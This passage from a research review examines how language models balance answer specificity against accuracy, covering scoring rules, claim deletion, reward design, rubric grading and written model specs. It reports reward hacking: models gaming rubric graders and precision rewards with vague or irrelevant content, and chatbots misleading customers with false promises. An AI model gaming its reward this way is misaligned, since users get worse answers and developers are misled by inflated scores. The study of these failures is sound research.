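Tests of factual knowledge usually accept only one level of detail. If the expected answer is Westcliff-on-Sea, "Essex" counts as wrong even though the town is in Essex. Yona and colleagues therefore gave each of 12,452 questions a list of correct answers from most to least specific, such as Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex and England. An answer is accurate if it matches anything on the list, and its informativeness is

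e^(−λ(i − 1))

where i is the position of the matching answer. Wrong answers and refusals score 0. With λ = 0.5, the town scores 1, the county 0.61 and the country 0.37. The researcher has to choose λ, and if it is 0, "England" is worth as much as the town.

Decoding with Response Aggregation (DRAG) is a proposed method for finding the right level of specificity. A model answers the same question several times, and a language model then states what the answers have in common, or says "I don't know" if they share nothing meaningful. For the Bils question, the method gives "1958".

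About half of the ordinary answers from Google's PaLM 2-M were wrong. When the researchers told it to admit ignorance, errors fell to just over a third, but it declined about 20% of the questions. With DRAG, the error rate was about the same, but the model declined only 7%. It gave correct but less specific answers to about 20% of the questions, compared with 5% for ordinary answering. Some of these may have been guesses, since a model can often get the country right from a person's name alone.

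### When is a detail worth the risk?

Ellinger and Groh offer a scoring rule that makes the trade-off explicit. A correct answer about a date earns

G = log(1000 / w) / log(1000 × 365)

where w is the width of the answer in years. A correct full date earns 1, a year 0.54, a decade 0.36 and a century 0.18. A wrong answer costs 1 point, and a refusal scores 0.

Suppose a model is certain of the year and has probability p of naming the right day. Giving the full date scores 2p − 1 points on average, and giving only the year scores 0.54, so the model should give the full date only if p is above 0.77. If it knows only the decade and each year is equally likely, naming a year scores −0.85 on average, while naming the decade scores 0.36.

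The right amount of detail also depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. With no penalty, giving the full date is worthwhile when p exceeds 0.54. Harsher penalties favour less specific answers, as in the earlier error-checking calculation.

Ellinger and Groh then trained four models to choose the level of detail themselves. They sampled 20 answers to each question about when and where famous people were born and died, and looked for the most specific value that at least 16 answers shared. They trained the model to give that value directly, or to say "I don't know" if there wasn't one. For comparison, they cut any detail beyond one fixed level from the untrained model's answers, choosing the level afterwards to give the highest score. The table shows the results for dates, with scores multiplied by 100.

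| Model | Accuracy: untrained | Trained | Fixed level | Score: untrained | Trained | Fixed level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 14% | 56% | 87% | −74 | 3 | 3 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 38% | 70% | 75% | −24 | 30 | 15 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 61% | 70% | 84% | 20 | 38 | 29 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 50% | 63% | 83% | −3 | 16 | 30 |

Cutting every answer back to a fixed level of precision gave all four models their highest accuracy. The smallest model reached 87% by never giving a date more precise than the century, which is too coarse to be useful to someone who wants a birthday. Training produced clearly better scores for two models, but for Gemma, the largest, never giving a date more precise than the year worked better. On other kinds of factual question, all four trained models were more likely to give a coarser answer when the untrained model had been less confident, as they should.

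### Deleting uncertain claims

A long answer contains many claims, and a model may know some of them much better than others. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, delete the doubtful ones until the answers meet a target error rate:

1. GPT-4 writes an answer and splits it into separate claims.
2. It answers the same question five more times, and each claim's score is the number of these answers that contain it.
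3. The researchers check every claim in a set of calibration answers. For each answer, they find the lowest cut-off score that leaves only true claims.
4. They choose a cut-off that is high enough for the target share of these answers. With 99 answers and a target of 80%, they take the 80th lowest of the 99 cut-offs.
5. When a new question arrives, the system deletes every claim below the cut-off and joins the rest into an answer.

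If the new questions resemble the calibration questions, at least 80% of answers will then contain no false claims on average. For GPT-4's biographies, the share with no false claims rose from about 25% to 80%, while about half of the claims remained. The biography of the journalist Michael Valpy no longer included his birth date or award nominations, but it still outlined his career.

This guarantee has a weakness, which is that an empty answer counts as a success because it contains no false claims. In *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026), GPT-6 Luna searched Wikipedia to answer 60 questions that people had typed into Google. Before any deletion, 65% of its answers were fully supported by evidence. With a target of 95%, only 17% of questions still received an answer, and 89% of those answers were fully supported. Counting empty answers as successes gives a success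 rate of about 98%, but the share of questions with a non-empty, fully supported answer fell from 65% to about 15%.

*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem with other models and finds that the guarantee can fail when new questions differ from the calibration set. It proposes checking whether the remaining claims contain enough information to answer the question.

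Developers can also train a model to leave out doubtful facts from the start. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Factuality on Demand*, trained a small Mistral model to write biographies that met a requested level of accuracy. When they asked for 100% accuracy, the share of fully correct biographies rose from zero to 23.6%. When they asked for 90%, an easier target, only 12.6% of biographies met it. The model probably wrote much less when asked for 100%.

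### Generalising instead of deleting

When a claim is partly true, deleting all of it removes more than the error. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, give the example of Google's Bard chatbot, which said in 2023 that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system. The telescope has taken such pictures, but it wasn't the first. Removing "very first" would have corrected the error and kept the useful part.

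In one method, a model rates its confidence in each claim and writes progressively less specific versions of the doubtful ones. It keeps the most specific version that meets a chosen confidence threshold, and deletes the claim only if none does. Across five models, this lowered the average error rate by 21% for biographies and 13% for a broader set of questions, compared with only deleting claims while keeping the same amount of information. People and AI judges generally preferred the resulting answers to the originals, so making an answer less specific doesn't necessarily reduce approval.

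Making claims less specific may help little when a model is already accurate. In *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 2,280 questions, and 92.3% of its 11,705 claims were supported. Deleting doubtful claims left 10,823, of which 98.8% were supported. A system that could also make claims less specific left 11,085, of which 98.7% were supported. These figures imply that it made only about 260 claims less specific, or 2% of the total. An all-or-nothing system that refused to give doubtful answers left only 7,365 claims.

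Generalising can also go too far. In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025) sampled 100 answers to each question and had GPT-4o write statements broad enough to cover more and more of them. For a question about where the singer Pepi Litman was born, "Kiev" became "a major cultural and historical center of Ukraine". They used such examples to train a model to rewrite claims for a requested level of confidence. It changed a footballer's birth date from "May 8, 1994" to "the year 1994", and then to "a day that is not a typical or common birthdate". The last version gives the reader almost no information and is less candid than "I don't know".

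### What happens when accuracy is the reward?

Precision is the share of an answer's claims that are correct. An answer with ten claims, eight of them correct, has a precision of 0.8. An answer with two safe claims, both correct, has a precision of 1.0 but a quarter as many correct claims. A chatbot rewarded only for precision should therefore learn to give the shorter answer.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, say that they saw this in their experiments, but their detailed results are more complicated. They first trained a small Llama model to imitate the most precise of ten sample answers to each question. This raised precision from 45.0% to 55.9% but cut the number of correct claims per answer from 23.5 to 17.5. They then used reinforcement learning with the reward

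R = F/(T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · B

F is the number of correct claims and T is the total. B is 1 if an AI judge prefers the answer over one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. The first term rewards precision, the second rewards detail, and the third rewards relevance and general quality. The table shows averages over six tests. GPT-4o judged how often each model's answers beat the original model's.

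| Reward | Precision | Correct claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision alone didn't make these answers emptier by the study's own measure. The total number of claims fell from about 46 to 40, but the number of correct claims rose. The formula may have helped, because adding 1 to T, the total number of claims, penalises very short answers. The ten-claim answer, with eight correct claims, scores 8/11, or 0.73, while the two-claim answer scores 0.67. But an answer with three safe claims scores 0.75, which is higher than the ten-claim answer.

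The answers became less relevant instead. In an early experiment, a model asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" replied that he was an immigration attorney, said it had few details about his work, and then listed correct facts about immigration law. These facts were specific enough to check but gave almost no information about Wildes. Adding a reward for detail encouraged more of these general statements, which raised both precision and the number of correct claims, but the win rate fell to 36.9%. Only the relevance term brought the win rate back above 50%.

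The win rates that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues report reflect an AI judge's preferences, because they didn't have people evaluate the answers. They also left a gap in the reward untested. "Born in 1958" and "born in the twentieth century" each count as one correct claim, so a model could make its claims vaguer without lowering its precision or detail scores. Only the relevance judge could penalize this, and in Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment AI judges chose vague answers more often than people did.

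Other projects have added similar safeguards. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines a factuality reward, a reward model's score and a length penalty. The score will discourage vagueness only if the reward model penalises vague answers. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) started with a reward for covering the points on a checklist, which models learned to exploit. It then also required each part of an answer to be correct and necessary, which should penalise a digression like the one about immigration law.

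A rule that rewards detail can still favour generic answers if the model makes enough mistakes. Ellinger and Groh ranked correct answers above refusals, refusals above wrong answers, and the more specific of two correct answers above the other. Under this rule, generic answers such as "an author" won more often than they lost against every model, trained or untrained. The trained models were right on only 36% to 53% of these questions, which gave the safer generic answers an advantage.

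### Measuring how specific an answer is

To reward the right amount of specificity, developers need a way to measure it, and the simplest is to count checkable claims. This works for comparing a paragraph of facts with a paragraph of platitudes, but an exact birth date counts no more than a birth century, and irrelevant facts count as much as relevant ones. Researchers also differ on which claims to count. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues count only correct claims, whereas Gong and colleagues' formal definition of informativeness includes false ones, so an invented detail would make an answer more informative by that definition.

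Goren and colleagues instead score a claim by how many possibilities it rules out:

I = 1 − log(number of people the claim fits) / log(number of people)

The numbers come from Wikidata, a public database with entries for about 12.4 million people. It lists 20,313 people born in London, so "born in London" scores 0.39. "Born in England" fits 135,340 people and scores 0.28. A claim that fits everyone scores 0, so this measure detects empty statements better than a simple count does.

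But a claim can rule out many people without being useful. Someone's exact shoe size would score well in a biography, although few readers want to know it. The scores also depend on which people Wikidata includes. Advice is even harder to score, because no database lists the possibilities that "exercise supports health" rules out.

Judges can assess any kind of text, but they often disagree. Ellinger and Groh asked two people which of two answers was more specific, or whether the answers were equal or impossible to compare. The two people gave the same verdict on 68% of 200 pairs, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.55. GPT-6 Luna matched the final verdicts they reached after resolving their disagreements 73.5% of the time.

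*Granuscore* (Ellinger, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026) presents an automatic measure that estimates how fine-grained a text is from a numerical representation of its meaning, without needing a reference answer or list of levels. On the 162 pairs that people could put in order, however, its kappa was only 0.26, compared with 0.38 for counting words. Combining the two raised it to 0.48. A developer who used the combination as a reward would therefore be partly rewarding length, which a chatbot can increase without adding information.

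## Which changes to training reduce the preference for vagueness?

Researchers have roughly halved reward models' preference for vague answers by retraining them on pairs in which the vague answer is labeled worse. They didn't train a chatbot with the corrected reward models, so the effect on chatbots' answers is unknown. Developers can also show raters the consequences of an answer, grade answers against a checklist, or write rules against evasion, but tests of these methods have mostly measured faults other than vagueness. A chatbot penalized for vagueness may learn to make up details.

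### Vague answers that lose

Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models chose the vaguer of two answers about 61% of the time, and they tried to correct this with new training data. They took preference pairs in which neither answer was vague and had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to make it vague, leaving the chosen answer unchanged. They then trained the reward models further on 1,000 of these pairs.

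The retrained models chose the vague answer about 31% of the time, down 29.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 16.5 to 43.2). People chose it in an estimated 12–20% of pairs, so retraining only partly corrected the preference. The models also disagreed with the human majority 22.7 points less often (9.4 to 36.0). Their scores on RewardBench, a general test of whether reward models pick the better answer, hardly changed.

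Correcting several preferences at once worked less well. With 500 pairs each for vagueness, length and jargon, the models still chose the vague answer 38.5% of the time, and RewardBench scores fell by about 0.9%. The smaller number of vagueness pairs may explain the weaker result.

Retraining may also overcorrect. When Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained reward models to favor lists less, the models' disagreement with people rose by 4.7 points. Retraining against sycophancy raised it by 3.8 points. Both increases could be due to chance, but overcorrection is plausible because the original models had no excess preference to remove. They favored lists about as much as people did, and sycophancy less.

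The vagueness result may not extend to other kinds of vague language. GPT-4o wrote the vague answers for both retraining and the test under the same instruction to give a broad overview. The models may have learned to penalize overviews but not slogans or stock advice. The losing answer in each new pair had also already lost before GPT-4o made it vague. Comparing the chosen answer with a vague version of itself would isolate vagueness better.

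### How a penalty can produce invented detail

The vague answer loses in every new pair, so none has a vague but true answer beating a specific but false one. A reward model could fit these pairs perfectly by learning concreteness bias, which means giving detailed answers higher scores whether or not the details are true.

The earlier error-checking example shows how this could affect a chatbot. The vague answer in that example earns 1.2 points, or −0.8 if the rater takes off two points for its lack of content. Suppose the chatbot doesn't know the subject well, so each of the specific answer's four claims has a 60% chance of being right. The table shows which answer has the highest expected score.

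| Errors the rater catches | Score of the specific answer | Best answer without the penalty | Best answer with the penalty | With the penalty, if "I don't know" scores 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 | Specific | Specific | Specific |
| 25% | 0.4 | Vague | Specific | Specific |
| 35% | −0.4 | Vague | Specific | "I don't know" |
| 50% | −1.6 | Vague | Vague | "I don't know" |

If the rater catches between 15% and 40% of errors, a penalty for vagueness makes the chatbot switch from a vague answer to a specific one that contains an average of 1.6 false claims. Giving "I don't know" a score of zero helps only if the rater catches more than 30% of errors. Developers who penalise vagueness therefore also need to check facts, or to give partial credit for true but less specific claims.

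### Judging advice by its results

A rater who judges advice immediately has to guess how well it will turn out, and a chatbot can influence that guess by sounding optimistic. Liang and colleagues tried to remove this incentive in a new version of their simulated shop, where the customer learned whether the product had the required feature before judging the service. False promises couldn't improve the outcome because it depended on the product's actual features.

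A study of 200 people compared this hindsight feedback with ordinary feedback, and half of them used each chatbot. Participants could ask about the price or the feature they needed, and they saw answers the chatbot had written in advance.

| | Ordinary feedback | Hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction afterwards | 2.65 | 3.71 |
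| Purchase score (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

Customers of the chatbot trained on ordinary feedback did worse, on average, than if they had bought nothing, which scores 0. Hindsight feedback also improved simulated customers' choices of restaurants and university courses. The chatbot trained on hindsight feedback in the shop scored better on separate tests of hallucination, averaging 0.50 compared with 0.44 before training and 0.43 after ordinary feedback.

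The experiments didn't measure vagueness, and hindsight probably discourages false promises more reliably than empty answers. Participants who bought nothing received no further information, so if an empty answer had put them off, they wouldn't have found out that the shop sold a suitable TV. Liang and colleagues also ran simulations that gave the customer full information, which should make such missed opportunities easier to notice.

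Hindsight is harder to use when results come late. Someone who asks how to avoid heart disease may wait decades to find out whether the advice worked, and even then can't separate its effect from the effects of everything else in their life. A simulated outcome is available at once, but its accuracy depends on the information the simulator has. In the shop, the simulator had a list of which TVs had 8K resolution, but it would have no such list for someone considering a career change.

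Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the simulation at least give the chatbot no incentive to mislead, because its answers can't influence those errors. However, a simulator that wrongly predicts that bad advice will work will still reward it. It might also overrate vague advice. If a chatbot says "look after your heart" and the simulated user sensibly takes up running, the chatbot is rewarded for a plan it never gave. Developers could instead check an earlier result, such as whether the user can name a next step after reading the answer.

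### Checking for named content

A rubric is a list of things that a good answer to a particular question should contain, each with a weight. During training, a language model acting as the grader decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is

R = weight of the criteria met / total weight

Suppose a rubric for a question about exercise gives five points for recommending 150 minutes of moderate activity a week, and two points each for mentioning the heart, mentioning mood and advising a gradual start. The answer "Exercise is good for your heart and your mood, but start slowly" earns 6 of the 11 points, or 55%, without giving the most important fact.

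*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) identifies this as a general weakness of adding up criteria, since an answer can make up for missing a critical one by meeting easier ones. One alternative is to group criteria and give credit only if an answer meets every criterion in the group. If the four exercise criteria formed one group, the vague answer would score zero.

The grader also has to check for the exact content. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on medical and scientific questions with either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). They tested the medical versions on HealthBench, a separate set of health questions. With the weak grader, the model's score peaked at 0.293 and then fell by a quarter of its gain. With the stronger grader, the score kept rising and reached 0.316.

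Three more capable models also rechecked criteria that the grader had just begun to credit. On medical questions, all three rejected 39% of the new credits from the weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, early in training and 65% by the end. GPT-4o-mini had wrongly credited only about 10% of criteria on the untrained model's medical answers, so training seems to have pushed the model towards answers that the grader wrongly credits. With the stronger grader, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21%.

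Some of these mistakes would help a vague answer. In 21% of the 53,447 wrongly credited cases, the grader accepted an answer that was on topic but didn't make the required claim. In another 18%, it inferred a claim that the answer never stated, much as voters supply a meaning for a vague candidate's promise. The two graders made similar kinds of mistakes, but the weak one made about seven times as many.

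A careful grader can still encourage unsupported detail if the rubric mostly rewards including more content. Even when the model was trained with the stronger grader, AI judges given the rubric preferred its answers, while judges without the rubric preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues link this to longer answers with more claims, although their evidence is correlational. One would expect this result if the rubric rewards content and doesn't penalize made-up claims.

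*MetaRubric* (2026) tries to reduce the preference for vagueness by basing credit on whether the content is supported as well as whether it is present. It also revises the scoring criteria during training in response to the model's errors.

### Written rules against vague answers

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Claude should behave, treats some vagueness as a form of dishonesty. It defines "epistemic cowardice" as giving "deliberately vague or non-committal answers to avoid controversy or to placate people". Claude may still keep its opinions on contested political topics to itself while discussing the arguments on each side. The definition covers only deliberate vagueness, and a chatbot may be vague only because a reward model scored vague answers higher. But Anthropic also objects to needlessly cautious, "wishy-washy" answers, whatever the reason.

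In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) similarly tells models to avoid "false neutrality" and excessive qualifications when a question has no moral ambiguity or valid opposing view. For example, a model asked whether tall people should be allowed to play sports should say yes, not call the question complex.

Another example of a violation is close to a glittering generality. When a user asks about Tiananmen Square, the chatbot replies that the square's story is "one of cultural and historical significance" and praises its heritage without mentioning the 1989 massacre.

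The Spec also discourages false precision. A model that is unsure how many species of large animals died out in the last ice age should answer "over 100" rather than give an exact figure such as 127. OpenAI ranks a confident right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The ranking omits answers that are too vague to be right or wrong.

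OpenAI revised the Spec again in August 2026. The summary of changes in its *Model Release Notes* lists new guidance on unsupported premises and on being clear about a model's limits, but no change to the rule on false neutrality.

In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, OpenAI researchers Guo and Wolfe (2026) report that the company's newer models follow the Spec more closely. They tested models on 596 prompts and had GPT-5 Thinking grade the answers. Compliance was 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. These figures are weak evidence that the written rules caused the improvement, because newer models are also more capable and the Spec has changed since OpenAI trained the older ones. The prompts cover 225 rules, with fewer than three per rule on average, so we can't learn much from them about vagueness in particular.

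Anthropic's 2022 experiment with Constitutional AI is a clearer example of written rules changing behaviour. Evasive answers almost disappeared once an AI model following written principles replaced people in judging harm.

User feedback may also reduce evasion. OpenAI says its March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant cut unnecessary caveats and directly reflected user feedback. The company doesn't say how it used that feedback, but the change fits the evidence that people usually dislike answers that deflect.

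### Which remedy fits which cause?

The remedies address different possible causes of vagueness. Raters may not penalise empty answers, the reward model may learn from the pooled ratings of people who want different things, or training may over-optimise the reward, which enlarges its small errors.

| Remedy | Unpenalised emptiness | Pooled raters | Over-optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual retraining | Yes, for the kinds of vagueness in the new pairs | No | No |
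| Hindsight feedback | Partly, if raters can see what the answer failed to provide | No | Partly, because the reward is closer to the real goal |
| Rubrics | Yes, if the grader checks for exact content | Only if the rubric fits the individual user | No, unless developers add safeguards |
| Written rules | Yes, if raters or graders apply them | Partly, by calling for clarifying questions | No |

Over-optimisation needs separate safeguards, because even a corrected reward model makes mistakes that training can exploit. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in rubrics before training starts. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random selection of criteria at each training step, so that the chatbot isn't trained towards a fixed list. Dropout alone may do little to reduce vagueness. In the exercise example, the vague answer would get full marks at any step that drops the 150-minute criterion.

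Developers can also stop training before the answers get worse, but they can't tell from the training reward when to do so. Mahmoud and colleagues found that this reward kept rising almost to the end, even when the stronger models' scores had peaked much earlier. They propose showing the chatbot a rubric, letting it write answers, and comparing how likely it is to write those answers with and without the rubric. The gap between the two probabilities shrinks as the chatbot learns the rubric's criteria. In all four of their main training runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the stronger models' scores peaked.

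Penalising vagueness can leave users worse off when the preference for it comes from pooling raters with different needs. In the earlier fitness example, each specific plan was worth an average of only 3.3, because two thirds of the users had no use for it. If the general answer is worth 6 to everybody, a penalty that ranks the running plan above it cuts the average benefit from 6 to 3.3. The same penalty would raise the average to 3.3 if the general answer were worth only 2.

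A chatbot can avoid this choice by finding out what the user wants. Under OpenAI's Spec, if a user asks for help with a Valentine's card for their husband, the model should ask about the couple's memories and the tone the user wants, and a card full of generic romantic phrases is a violation. But the model shouldn't ask when a reasonable guess will do. If a user asks about colleges in Rochester, it should list those in Rochester, New York, and offer to help if the user meant a different Rochester.
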